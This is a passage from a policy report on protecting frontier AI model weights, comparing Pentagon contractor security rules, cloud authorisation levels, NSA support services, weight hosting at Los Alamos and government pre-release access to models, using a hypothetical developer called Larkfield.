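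If hackers get into one of these systems, the supplier must tell the Pentagon within 72 hours of discovering the breach. It must work out which machines, accounts and data the hackers reached, including on other parts of its network, and send any malicious software it isolates to the Pentagon's Cyber Crime Center. It must also keep copies of the affected systems and relevant network traffic records for at least 90 days, in case the Pentagon wants them, and give investigators access to any other information or equipment they need for forensic work.

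The government promises to protect the trade secrets it obtains in this way, but may pass them to counter-intelligence agencies, police, organisations that the incident might affect, anyone helping to deal with it, and certain support contractors. It has even more freedom with the incident report, which counts as government information although the company wrote it, and the Pentagon may use it for "any other lawful Government purpose".

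Suppose Larkfield adapts a model for the Navy on a network that also holds its main weights, and a hacker breaks in. Larkfield would have to copy the affected machines, which might contain the weights, and the Pentagon could ask for the copies. The clause has no exception for weights. Larkfield could avoid most of this risk by doing its military work on a separate network, which would also leave fewer systems that have to meet the 110 requirements.

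### How the Pentagon checks

The Pentagon long relied on suppliers' own word that they complied with its security rules. In 2020 it set up the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check their compliance. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) describes its three levels. *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026), a summary by the law firm Troutman, explains which checks still apply.

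| Level | What the supplier handles | Requirements | Planned check | Status since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary contract information not meant for the public | 15 | Self-assessment every year | In force |
| 2 | Sensitive unclassified information | 110 | Self-assessment every three years, or an outside assessor if the information is defence-related | Self-assessment in force, outside assessment suspended |
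| 3 | The most critical unclassified information | 134 | Pentagon assessors every three years | Suspended |

The Pentagon began to phase in its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme on November 10, 2025, and planned to start requiring outside assessments widely a year later. On July 13, 2026, it suspended that step and gave a task force 60 days to review the whole programme. *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (Lopez, 2026) reports that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" for small businesses and a shortage of assessors. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the task force had outlined some short- and medium-term changes by late October. There appears to be no new date for outside assessments.

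Estimates of the cost vary because they measure different things. In 2021 the Pentagon estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type. The Small Business Administration, which advocates for small firms, puts the cost of compliance at up to about $593,800 for a small firm that needs an outside assessor and $388,600 for one that can assess itself. Even the lower of these two figures could ruin a machine shop with 20 employees. The higher is roughly what a frontier developer pays two counterintelligence specialists for a year, although a developer that brought its whole network under the rules would pay far more.

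The shortage of assessors is easier to verify. GAO counted 92 authorised assessment organisations in December 2025, for a defence industry of about 200,000 companies. If only a tenth of those companies needed an outside assessment every three years, each organisation would have to do more than 70 a year. The specialists interviewed in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) thought the country needed thousands of assessors. In March, GAO warned that the Pentagon had no documented plan for coping with a shortage. Four months later, the shortage helped to stop the programme.

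Officials disagree about whether the suspension was wise. Davies argues that an assessment shows a company's security on one day, while attackers keep changing their methods. "Compliance doesn't equal security," she told a conference in September (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). She also complained that the programme ignored the machines on factory floors. More than half of the 1,100 or so responses to the Pentagon's consultation supported a pause and some reform, but many respondents would save money as a result. Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer who helped create the programme, argues in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026) that this is the wrong time to loosen the standard.

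Davies is right that a certificate can go out of date, but that is a reason to check more often. The Pentagon has instead gone back to relying mainly on self-assessment, with some checks by its own assessors, even though the failures of that system led it to create the programme.

### What suppliers get from the NSA

The NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center provides most of the help, and the Pentagon pays for it. NSA's *DIB Cybersecurity Services* lists four services for the defence industrial base (DIB), the companies that supply the armed forces. A company may take one or all of them. The latest available figures for the number of users are GAO's, for August 2025.

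| Service | How it works | What the company reveals | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective DNS | Blocks connections to websites that the NSA or commercial firms consider hostile | The internet addresses its machines look up | More than 1,000 |
| Attack surface management | Scans the company's internet-facing systems and reports weaknesses in order of urgency | A map of those systems and their flaws | More than 1,300 |
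| Threat intelligence | Gives the company's analysts unpublished information about attackers and lets them ask questions | Whatever its analysts choose to share | More than 1,600 |
| Automated penetration testing | Imitates a hacker or a malicious employee inside the network | Possibly its internal weaknesses, depending on who sees the results | More than 500 |

A company qualifies if it has an active Pentagon contract, even as a subcontractor, or has access to non-public Pentagon information. Enrolling can take less than 30 minutes. The company signs an agreement, and commercial providers then help set up the services. Bailey Bickley, an NSA official, told ClearanceJobs that participation is voluntary and that both sides sign a non-disclosure agreement. Participants do not have to report break-ins to the centre, but they must still send the Pentagon any reports their contracts require.

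The Cyber Crime Center runs a second programme, which had more than 1,200 industry partners in April 2026, according to DC3's *Partnership Ecosystem*. One of its services analyses the traffic through a company's firewall, which reveals more about the company than a list of the addresses it looks up. ExecutiveGov reports that up to 95% of the programme's threat data is not available from commercial sources, though that data may still be of little use to a particular company.

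The NSA's services are free, but only around 1,600 companies use them, which is less than 1% of the defence industry. The number has grown from just over 1,000 in May 2024 (NSA, 2024). Many small suppliers have probably never heard of the services, and some may not want an intelligence agency near their networks, but there are no good figures on why companies don't sign up.

A supplier has the same duties under the clause whether or not it accepts the NSA's help, and enrolling brings no new inspections. Refusing the help would spare it only from sharing some data about its networks and promising confidentiality, so suppliers concede very little for the protection itself. However, companies usually qualify by holding a contract, and the contract imposes the clause's rules. A developer that took on Pentagon work only to get the NSA's services would therefore be accepting the clause in exchange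 for protection.

The NSA also accepts companies with access to non-public Pentagon information, so an agency could perhaps qualify Larkfield without buying anything, by sharing some of that information under a partnership agreement. NSPM-11 also allows agencies to give AI developers similar support without a sale. In September 2024 the centre's chief, Kristina Walter, told The Washington Times (2024) that the centre was forming a small number of partnerships with key AI companies. Some developers may therefore already receive help on unpublished terms.

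The services are useful but limited for protecting model weights. Protective DNS might stop malicious software from contacting its operator, and a scan might find a forgotten server before a foreign intelligence service does, but neither would stop an engineer from carrying the weights out on a disk.

### Whether the rules work

The rules have failed to make every supplier comply. Suppliers had to meet the 110 requirements by the end of 2017, but in 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that they were not doing so consistently. Some allowed weak passwords or did not require a second proof of identity. The audit showed that self-declaration was unreliable, but its sample was too small to show how many companies broke the rules.

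More recent surveys suggest that the problem persists. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) reports on two August surveys by Kiteworks and CyberSheath in which suppliers had grown more confident of their compliance but less able to demonstrate it. A survey by the assessment firm Redspin found that most respondents had a Level 2 certificate or were still working towards one despite the suspension, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. All three firms sell compliance products or services, so they have a reason to keep suppliers interested, and the companies that answer such surveys are probably keener than average.

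The government's strongest tool against false declarations is the False Claims Act, a Civil War-era law against defrauding the government. The rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million in 2022 to settle allegations that it had misrepresented its cybersecurity. Pennsylvania State University paid $1.25 million in 2024, and Raytheon and a firm that had bought one of its businesses paid $8.4 million in 2025.

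The case of MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor that paid $4.6 million in 2025, shows how inaccurate a self-assessment can be. The company told the Pentagon in 2021 that it had scored 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. The next year, a consultant it had hired put the score at −142. MORSECORP took almost a year to correct the figure, and by then the government had subpoenaed it.

A company can owe money under this law even if no hacker got in, because the offence is the false claim. Employees can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds. The former Aerojet Rocketdyne manager who brought that case received $2.61 million. If Larkfield signs a self-assessment, every security engineer who thinks it too generous will have a financial reason to sue. That makes the self-assessment more trustworthy than a voluntary promise in a developer's safety policy. The threat of a lawsuit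 matters more while outside assessments are suspended. But these lawsuits come years after the security failure, and by then a thief may have had the data for a long time.

Thefts have continued under the rules. The *Washington Post* reported in June 2018 that hackers working for the Chinese government had taken 614 gigabytes of material on submarine warfare, including plans for a new anti-ship missile, from a Navy contractor's unclassified network that January and February. The theft happened within weeks of the deadline for meeting the 110 requirements, and the public does not know whether the contractor had met them. In October 2022, US cyber agencies reported that several groups of skilled hackers had broken into another defence company, some as early as January 2021, and kept their access for months.

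These cases show that the rules do not reliably stop states, though the 110 requirements probably do keep out many criminals and some careless state operations. This is hard to confirm, because nobody has published a comparison of thefts from compliant and non-compliant companies, and the thefts that a second proof of identity prevents go unreported. But a developer would be unwise to treat a certificate as evidence that it could resist a determined foreign intelligence service. The extra 24 requirements at Level 3 are meant for such attackers, but the Pentagon has suspended the assessments that would have tested whether companies meet them.

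### RAND's options for AI developers

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues at RAND, 2025) examines what AI developers could learn from other industries' security rules. It covers seven American compliance regimes, including those for nuclear plants, chemical companies and health care, and draws on a literature review and interviews with experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

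They concluded that a regime needs four things: a capable body to run it, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and penalties or the power to withdraw benefits. Regimes weak in one of these have less widespread compliance and more gaps in security. The Pentagon's certification programme fits this finding. It had detailed requirements and a powerful customer behind it, but too few people to verify compliance.

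Mitch and colleagues set out four options for AI. The ratings below are their judgements, and the last column applies the distinction between orders, contract terms and formal conditions.

| Option | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry | How developers become bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards for all high-risk developers | High | High | Heavy | By law, whether or not they agree |
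| Approval of developers for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium | As a term of selling to the government |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium to low | Medium to low | Light | By joining |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Light | Only by what they agree to in return for the help |

The first option would need an act of Congress and a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The regulator's inspectors would visit sites, government hackers would test the defences, and the regulator could fine a developer or suspend its operations. Outside assessors would audit developers for federal approval, which the government could withdraw from any that fell short. The fourth option is close to what NSPM-11 offers and could include access to government penetration testing and staff vetting.

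Mitch and colleagues argue that strict government rules may be justified if frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, and that lighter arrangements make more sense if the risks are smaller. They warn that heavy rules could hold back innovation and keep small firms out. Their low rating for self-regulation with government help is fair for the industry as a whole, since a developer that neglects security can decline to take part. The rating is less informative about individual developers. If Larkfield already wants strong security, government intelligence and testing could improve its security considerably without enforcement.

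An AI regime would also have a different staffing problem from the Pentagon's. A few dozen assessors could cover the handful of frontier developers, but those assessors would have to understand huge clusters of AI chips and the software that moves weights between them. People with that knowledge can earn far more working for a developer.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Defence suppliers and AI developers share some enemies, and both can be attacked through the companies they buy from. DFARS 7012 addresses this by requiring suppliers to include the same clause in any subcontract that involves protected information. Larkfield could do something similar without government involvement by requiring the firms that handle its most sensitive systems to meet a security standard and report break-ins within 72 hours. This would help against attacks like the one Cathedral carried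 out through another company's software.

The comparison is weaker on ownership, because Larkfield guards its own property. A supplier guards information that belongs to the government or was produced for it, so the government has a natural right to set the rules and investigate a loss. The official definition of controlled unclassified information, which GAO quotes, excludes information that a company holds in its own systems and that neither came from an agency nor was created for one. Larkfield's general-purpose weights would normally fall outside the definition. A version that Larkfield trained on protected military data might not, so the contract should state which models the clause covers.

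A developer could comply fully with the Pentagon's rules and still leave its most valuable files unprotected, because the rules apply to systems that hold the government's data. If Larkfield puts its military work on a separate network, as it should, Pentagon assessors will have no reason to inspect the network that holds its main weights, so a government that wants to protect those weights has to write rules that cover them specifically.

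The 110 requirements would not be strict enough to protect model weights anyway. None of them limits how much data can leave a network, whereas RAND's SL4, the security level meant to stop routine state operations, includes such a limit. Weights are also harder to protect than a missile design, because a supplier can keep the design offline until an engineer needs it, while a developer's best model has to stay online to serve customers.

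The government also has less power over a developer as a customer. Lockheed Martin, the largest American defence company, made 73% of its sales to the US government in 2024, so losing those contracts would threaten its existence. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. By August 2025 its annualised revenue was more than $5 billion, so the agreement could bring in about 2% of that each year. A developer in this position can refuse terms that Lockheed would have to accept. This also weakens any regime that depends on federal purchasing, because the developers with the worst security could give up government work and keep their other customers.

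When a spy steals a missile design, the armed forces suffer most of the damage, and they are also the customer that set the security rules. But the theft of a dangerous AI model could hurt people who have no contract with its developer. That is a good argument for setting security rules through a law covering all frontier developers rather than through purchasing contracts.

Larkfield could still borrow the useful parts of the clause for a security agreement with an agency. Prompt incident reports and preserved evidence would help the agency spot an attack on several developers at once, and Larkfield could ask for intelligence about its own attackers in return. Larkfield should insist on changing the clause so that investigators examine, on its premises, any machine that holds weights, and take no copy away. It should also insist on a change that limits the agency to using its reports to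 defend against attacks and catch the attackers.

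## What cloud providers accepted to hold government secrets

Cloud companies resemble AI developers more closely than weapons makers do, because they run enormous data centres, sell the same technology to everyone and earn most of their money outside government. To store federal data, they have accepted contract terms on who may access their machines and where those machines may be. They accepted these terms to protect the government's data, not in exchange for protection of their own secrets. But officials who wanted to guard Larkfield's weights would probably start from the same rules, which have been in use long enough to judge how well they work.

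### The steps from FedRAMP to Secret

The US government set up the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) in 2011 to approve cloud services for federal agencies. It grades services Low, Moderate or High by how much harm a breach could do. The Pentagon adds further rules in the *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), written by its IT agency, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA). The guide sorts data into Impact Levels 2, 4, 5 and 6. It has no Level 1 or 3 because DISA dropped them years ago, according to FedScoop's *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide*.

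| Step | Data | Who may administer the system | Where it sits | Links to other networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP | Unclassified federal data | Screened staff, with no general citizenship rule | Under US jurisdiction at the High grade | Internet |
| Impact Level 2 | Public or less sensitive Pentagon data | Screened staff | Normally the United States | Internet |
| Impact Level 4 | Controlled unclassified information | US citizens, US nationals and permanent residents | United States or Pentagon sites | Through a gateway that the Pentagon monitors |
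| Impact Level 5 | More sensitive unclassified information, including national security systems | As at Level 4 | As at Level 4, with stronger separation from private customers | As at Level 4 |
| Impact Level 6 | Classified information up to Secret | US citizens with Secret clearances | Classified facilities under exclusive US jurisdiction | Only the Pentagon's Secret network |

The company hires an accredited outside assessor to check its service. DISA reviews the results and can grant a provisional authorisation. Each military customer then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. According to the assessment firm Schellman, a company can reuse much of its FedRAMP evidence for the Pentagon's levels.

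The biggest change comes at Level 6. Up to Level 5, a company can sometimes adapt its ordinary service. Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization* describes a Level 5 approval that requires customers to use Assured Workloads, a set of software controls over where data sits and who can support it. At Level 6, the company has to run a separate copy of its service, including the systems that manage it. Coalfire's *DoD Cloud Computing Impact Level 6* describes this as a closed environment. It is fairly close to the isolated networks that RAND recommends for weights. It would suit a model that only officials use, but Larkfield could not serve the public from it.

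### A separate cloud for the intelligence agencies

DISA's guide covers data only up to Secret, and the intelligence agencies arranged their own cloud services for Top Secret data. In 2013 the CIA gave Amazon Web Services a ten-year contract, reportedly worth $600 million, to build a cloud for the agencies. Amazon opened it the following year, behind the agencies' own defences and with no connection to the internet. It added a region for Secret data in 2017. In 2020 the CIA chose Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM to compete for work under a successor contract.

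Amazon kept ownership of its technology and ran the service itself, while the agencies paid for what they used, much as other customers do. It had to staff the region with people who held security clearances and accept the region's isolation. As a result, most of the engineers who write Amazon's software cannot log in to repair it there, and new versions must pass checks before anyone carries them in. These concessions applied only to that region, and the CIA gained no known say over Amazon's commercial data centres, foreign customers or hiring of researchers.

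AI models already run on systems that hold government secrets. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had spent 18 months preparing an isolated Top Secret system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4 for American intelligence agencies. The model could read the agencies' files but could not learn from them, so no secrets would end up in its weights.

Nobody has publicly reported that outsiders stole data from these regions, though the agencies would have strong reasons to hide a theft. Isolation also does little to stop leaks by people with authorized access. Jack Teixeira, a junior member of the Air National Guard with a Top Secret clearance, worked on a classified network with no link to the public internet. He still posted hundreds of pages of secrets on the chat service Discord in 2022 and 2023.

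### Google and the NSA

In December 2009 Google discovered that hackers in China had broken into its network and stolen intellectual property. They also sought access to the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. The *Washington Post* reported in 2013 that they had also reached a database of surveillance orders from American courts, from which Beijing could have learned which of its agents the United States was watching. Google held those records only because the law required it to help with surveillance, so this duty had given China an extra reason to break in.

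Google asked the NSA for help. The *Washington Post* reported in February 2010 that the two were negotiating an agreement that would let the agency help analyse the attack without seeing users' searches or email. Shane Harris's book *@War* (2014) describes the deal as an exchange in which Google supplied information about traffic on its networks and the NSA supplied intelligence about foreign hackers. Neither side has published the text. A privacy group sued for the records, and in 2012 a federal appeals court allowed the NSA to refuse to confirm whether it had any.

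In October 2013 the *Washington Post* reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA and its British counterpart GCHQ were tapping the private cables linking Google's and Yahoo's data centres outside the United States. Google encrypted connections between users and its servers, but much of the traffic between its own data centres was still unencrypted. According to one document, 181 million records were sent to NSA headquarters in 30 days. The NSA could already obtain Google's data legally through court-supervised orders. The agency replied that it collected only on valid foreign intelligence targets. Google's chief legal officer said the company was outraged.

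There is no evidence that the NSA found the cables through its work with Google in 2010, and the leaked documents point to help from a telecommunications company. The case still shows the risk of relying on an agency's good will, because whatever the defensive side of the NSA had promised, the other side still collected Google's data abroad. Google fixed the problem by encrypting the links, which it had already begun to do. After the 2009 break-in, it had also redesigned its internal network so that computers inside the office received no special trust. Google needed no state conditions for either change. The NSA's intelligence may have helped a great deal in 2010, but outsiders can't tell because the agreement is secret.

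### The key that opened officials' email

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) reports that industry analysts link the 2009 intruders to Storm-0558, a Chinese espionage group that broke into Microsoft's email service in 2023. The board, a US government panel of officials and private experts, found that Storm-0558 had reached the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and had downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

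When someone logs in, Microsoft's servers issue a digital pass and sign it with a secret key. Storm-0558 had obtained a signing key from 2016 and was using it to make its own passes. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw let it open almost any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021 but had put this off.

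The State Department noticed the intrusion first, through an alert its own staff had written. The alert relied on a log that Microsoft at the time provided only to customers who paid for a premium service. Microsoft examined 46 hypotheses but still did not know how or when the hackers got the key when the board published its report. In September 2023, Microsoft had published a likely explanation. It told the board in November that the explanation was inaccurate, but did not correct it publicly until March 2024.

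The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that other cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked. Microsoft had been selling cloud services with FedRAMP approval for years, so the approval process had not made the company adopt those controls. The board recommended updating FedRAMP and allowing special reviews after serious incidents. Its findings deserve a lot of weight, because it interviewed 20 organisations and had Microsoft's full cooperation. Joyce (2024), a board member, did credit Microsoft in *Cyber Safety Review Board* with significant effort to improve its foundations. The Trump administration has since disbanded the board.

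A signing key is a tiny file, so the limits on outgoing data that protect a terabyte of weights won't prevent its theft. If Larkfield's storage gives access to anyone with a valid pass, a thief can steal the provider's key, use it to forge one, and copy the weights as an apparently authorised user. A cap on the connection would still slow the copying. Larkfield should therefore control the cap itself, ask how the provider stores its signing keys, and pay for the fullest logs available.

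### Microsoft's digital escorts

In July 2025 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, revealed that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems for nearly a decade. The systems held data at Impact Levels 4 and 5, which only US citizens, US nationals and permanent residents may handle. Microsoft therefore hired "digital escorts", Americans with clearances who acted as intermediaries between the engineers and the systems.

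An engineer in China would file a request, meet an escort on a video call, and send commands for the escort to enter into the Pentagon's cloud. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one escort told reporters. One staffing company advertised the escort job at $18 an hour. The main requirement was a Secret clearance, and technical skills were only preferred. The company's team of about 50 handled hundreds of these sessions a month.

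Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who negotiated with the government, said Pentagon officials had suggested hiring US citizens to maintain the cloud. Microsoft thought this would make the service too expensive. Federal guidance already said that people escorting maintenance workers in person should be technically qualified. Microsoft's escorts had security clearances but largely lacked the technical qualifications.

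Microsoft says it told the government about the escorts. The security plan it submitted in February 2025, which ProPublica obtained, mentions "escorted access" about two-thirds of the way through its 125 pages. But it describes the people being escorted only as "non-screened personnel" and never mentions China or foreign engineers. Kratos, which Microsoft paid, carried out the annual assessments, and DISA accepted the plan. Kratos denies that its approval is for sale, but an assessor chosen and paid by the supplier has little reason to raise awkward questions that the government has not asked.

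Microsoft says that foreign engineers had no direct access to customers' data and that it monitored the sessions closely. A former engineer who worked on the system argued that the damage they could do was limited. Nobody has shown that any of the foreign engineers attacked the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an investigation and a new audit in August, as ProPublica reported, but there appear to be no public findings from either. Hegseth conceded that Microsoft had designed the programme "to comply with contracting rules". For anyone drafting such rules, the most useful lesson is that Microsoft could apparently satisfy the rule by having a cleared American enter the commands, even though the Pentagon had little idea what the commands did.

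Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Pentagon systems in July 2025. That September, ProPublica reported, the Pentagon banned staff from adversarial countries, required escorts to understand the technology, and told providers to log who was under escort and what commands they ran. These rules are better because they address the escorts' competence and create a record of the work. In December, Congress wrote a ban into law. According to GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA*, citizens of countries of concern may not maintain, use or receive information about Pentagon cloud systems. ProPublica lists the countries as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

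The ban could affect a developer that was not involved with the escorts. If Larkfield runs a model in the Pentagon's cloud, a Chinese citizen on its staff may be unable to help fix the model, even if that person designed the part that failed. Larkfield would have to choose its support team partly by nationality, though only for that copy of the model.

### Weights on rented computers

Most frontier developers rent at least some of their computing power. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and OpenAI rents from Microsoft, Oracle and others. Google is the main exception, because it owns most of what it uses. For the others, a cloud provider also holds the weights, and the developer depends on that provider's staff, signing keys and suppliers. A government agreement that covers only Larkfield's offices and employees would not cover the building where the weights are stored.

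FedRAMP and DISA approve particular services, and a newly built cluster of AI chips may not be among them. Rather than rely on the provider's approvals alone, Larkfield should ask whether the exact machines that will hold its weights fall inside the approved boundary, and who repairs them overnight. The answers may differ between the provider's government and commercial regions.

Renting cloud servers also gives the state another way to obtain a developer's weights. American authorities can get an order requiring a cloud company to hand over a customer's stored files, and a court can forbid the company to tell the customer. An order for a frontier model would be extraordinary, and there is no public example of one. Still, if the cloud company can read the stored weights, an agency may be able to get them even after the developer has refused to provide them.

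### OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos

OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Scientists there and at the other two nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share it. In May 2025, OpenAI representatives accompanied by armed security carried in the weights of its o3 model in locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*.

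Venado moved to a classified network later that year, and several unclassified science projects lost access as a result. NNSA (2025), the part of the Energy Department that runs the weapons programme, said in an August statement that the move had always been planned and listed uses such as studying how plutonium ages.

OpenAI promised "careful and selective review of use cases" in nuclear security work and said its researchers with security clearances would consult on safety. Neither OpenAI nor the laboratory has published the contract, so the public does not know who can copy the weights, when the laboratory must delete the model, whether OpenAI can see logs, or whether it can veto a use or only comment on it.

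OpenAI kept some control. It chose which model to send, and nothing suggests that the laboratory gets newer ones automatically. Its researchers with security clearances can ask how scientists use the model. But OpenAI cannot remotely monitor a closed network or switch the model off, which it could do with an ordinary customer. It might also find it hard to withdraw the model. Gary Grider, who runs high-performance computing at the laboratory, told Vox he was surprised by "how fast people became dependent on it".

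The laboratory probably protects its copy better than most companies could, but OpenAI still had the original. Suppose a developer's own copy has a 10% chance of being stolen over some period, and a copy at a laboratory has a 1% chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least one copy is 1 − (0.90 × 0.99), or 10.9%, slightly higher than without the laboratory's copy. Hosting at a laboratory protects a model only if the developer deletes its less secure copies, which it can hardly do with a model it sells to the public.

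*A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a different benefit. Fear of severe retaliation could deter thieves, because the United States might mistake an attempt to steal a company's model from such a site for spying on nuclear weapons. This is plausible for the copy at the laboratory, but the developer may well be the weaker partner, and the article also points out that hardened sites push attackers towards weaker partners.

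OpenAI's own risk was modest because it released the more capable GPT-5 in the same month that NNSA announced o3's classified work. Sending an unreleased model would be a much bigger decision. OpenAI may face that decision, since it signed a memorandum with the Energy Department in December 2025 to explore further projects, according to OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025).

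### Hosting weights without handing them over

The sealed area that confidential computing creates on a chip lets a company use somebody else's machines without giving the owner a readable copy. Larkfield would send the host an encrypted file and keep the key. When a machine starts up, the chip measures the software it has loaded and signs a report with a secret the manufacturer built into it. Larkfield's key server checks the signature and compares the measurement with the software Larkfield approved. It sends the key straight into the sealed area only if both are right, so a machine with altered software doesn't receive the key.

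Building on this, a contract could require the host to run only software that Larkfield has signed. Larkfield could also issue keys that expire after a week, so that the model stops working at the end of the agreement and no one has to trust a promise to delete it. A landlord served with an order would have only an encrypted file to surrender. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among AI security priorities, and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth.

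The technique protects much better against a remote hacker than against the owner of the building. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. They put a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, and extracted the secrets that Intel and AMD processors use to sign their reports. With those secrets they could also defeat the checks used to verify Nvidia's AI chips. Larkfield would therefore still need cameras, tamper-evident seals, a rule that nobody opens a machine alone, and the right to inspect them.

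Encryption also does not limit how the host uses the model. A laboratory or ministry can ask it anything the approved software allows and use the answers to train another model to imitate it. Larkfield could build usage limits into that software, but the customer would have to agree to them.

On a network like Venado's, the key server has to be on site too, because the machines cannot contact Larkfield. Larkfield could put the server in a locked cabinet and have one of its cleared employees renew the keys each week. The government would still control the building, the guards and that employee's clearance. In a dispute, it could bar the employee and try to get into the cabinet. Larkfield could at least set the keys to expire before anyone was likely to get in.

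## Government access to unreleased models

OpenAI had already released o3 to the public when it carried the model's weights into Los Alamos. US agencies also want to examine models before release. They have a good reason, because a model that is unusually good at hacking could do a lot of damage in the weeks after its release, and officials want to repair important systems first. But an unreleased model is the most worth stealing, since freely available models are furthest behind it, and each new person or machine with access gives a thief another way in.

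### What "access" can mean

Officials and journalists use the word "access" for arrangements that expose very different things.

| Form of access | What officials can learn | What a thief could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Use through the company's service | How the model answers their questions | Use of the model through a stolen login, until the company closes the account |
| A test version with reduced safeguards | What the model can do when it does not refuse | The same, but without the refusals |
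| A copy on a government system | How the model handles secret tasks that the company cannot see | A second copy of the weights, if the thief can get past the system's protections |
| The weights as readable files | How the model works inside, and what it can do after more training | A complete model that runs on any suitable machine |
| Officials working inside the company | Plans, methods, test results and perhaps code | Whatever the officials know or have written down |

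When officials use the company's own service, the weights don't move, and the company can log every request. A thief with an official's login could still try to train an imitation on the answers. Suppose Larkfield allows each of 20 government testers 1,000 requests a day for 30 days. Someone who stole all 20 logins could collect at most 600,000 answers, whereas Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges in the distillation campaigns against it. A cap therefore slows this kind of copying, although automated tests may need a higher cap.

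To find the limits of what a model can do, testers need a version that does not refuse dangerous requests. A stolen login to that version is much worse than a stolen ordinary login, because the thief gets a model that will help with hacking before defenders have had time to prepare. Larkfield should keep these accounts separate, tie them to physical security keys and close them on the day the tests end.

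One reason for agencies to want a copy on their own machines is the loss of access that DiMolfetta reported in June (*Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, 2026). Another is that Larkfield's staff could read the questions an agency sends to the company's service, and those questions may reveal which foreign network the agency is interested in.

Officials can usually find out what a model can do without readable weights. They need the weights mainly to study the model's internals or train it further, and Larkfield could run those experiments for them on its own machines. If Larkfield hands over the files instead, it cannot check that the agency later deletes every copy.

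The notes that testers keep can be valuable too. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target. It also says that companies that take part in government reviews are likely to face probing questions about their models' design, training data and test results. The answers could reveal methods that a thief can use without stealing the weights.

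### The executive order of June 2, 2026

Section 3 of the White House's June 2, 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, contains the main US rules on early access. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cyber-defence agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and to design a voluntary framework for showing models to the government.

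The NSA director decides which models qualify as "covered frontier models", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The threshold concerns only hacking, so a model that was dangerous in another way, such as helping to design a biological weapon, could fall below it. The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that a developer may therefore not know in advance whether its model will qualify, and that outsiders get no chance to comment on the criteria. A French or British developer would also be submitting its model to a foreign intelligence service, and its own government might object.

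Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer can also help officials choose those partners, which might include banks or power companies that need to repair their systems early. Ropes & Gray warn that this choice could favour some companies over their competitors.

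The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If Larkfield gives its partners three weeks, the public release comes 51 days after officials first see the model. Free models may catch up within a year, so those 51 days would use up about a seventh of Larkfield's lead. The loss could be smaller, because Larkfield can do its own final tests during the same weeks.

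The order makes government access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These requirements appear to bind the government. An insider-risk term, for example, could require the agency to vet and monitor the officials who log in. The term on use may matter most to Larkfield, because the NSA wants to use these models as well as test them, and only an explicit limit would stop it from using them during the review. But the order sets out none of these terms in detail and creates no rights that a company can enforce in court. Under an older law, an official who leaks trade secrets can already face up to a year in prison, but that law does not make the agency's computers safer. Larkfield would therefore need the terms in a signed agreement.

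The order also does not specify what happens to flaws that the model finds in other companies' software during the review. It sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate repairs, but does not require the NSA to pass on everything it learns from a test.

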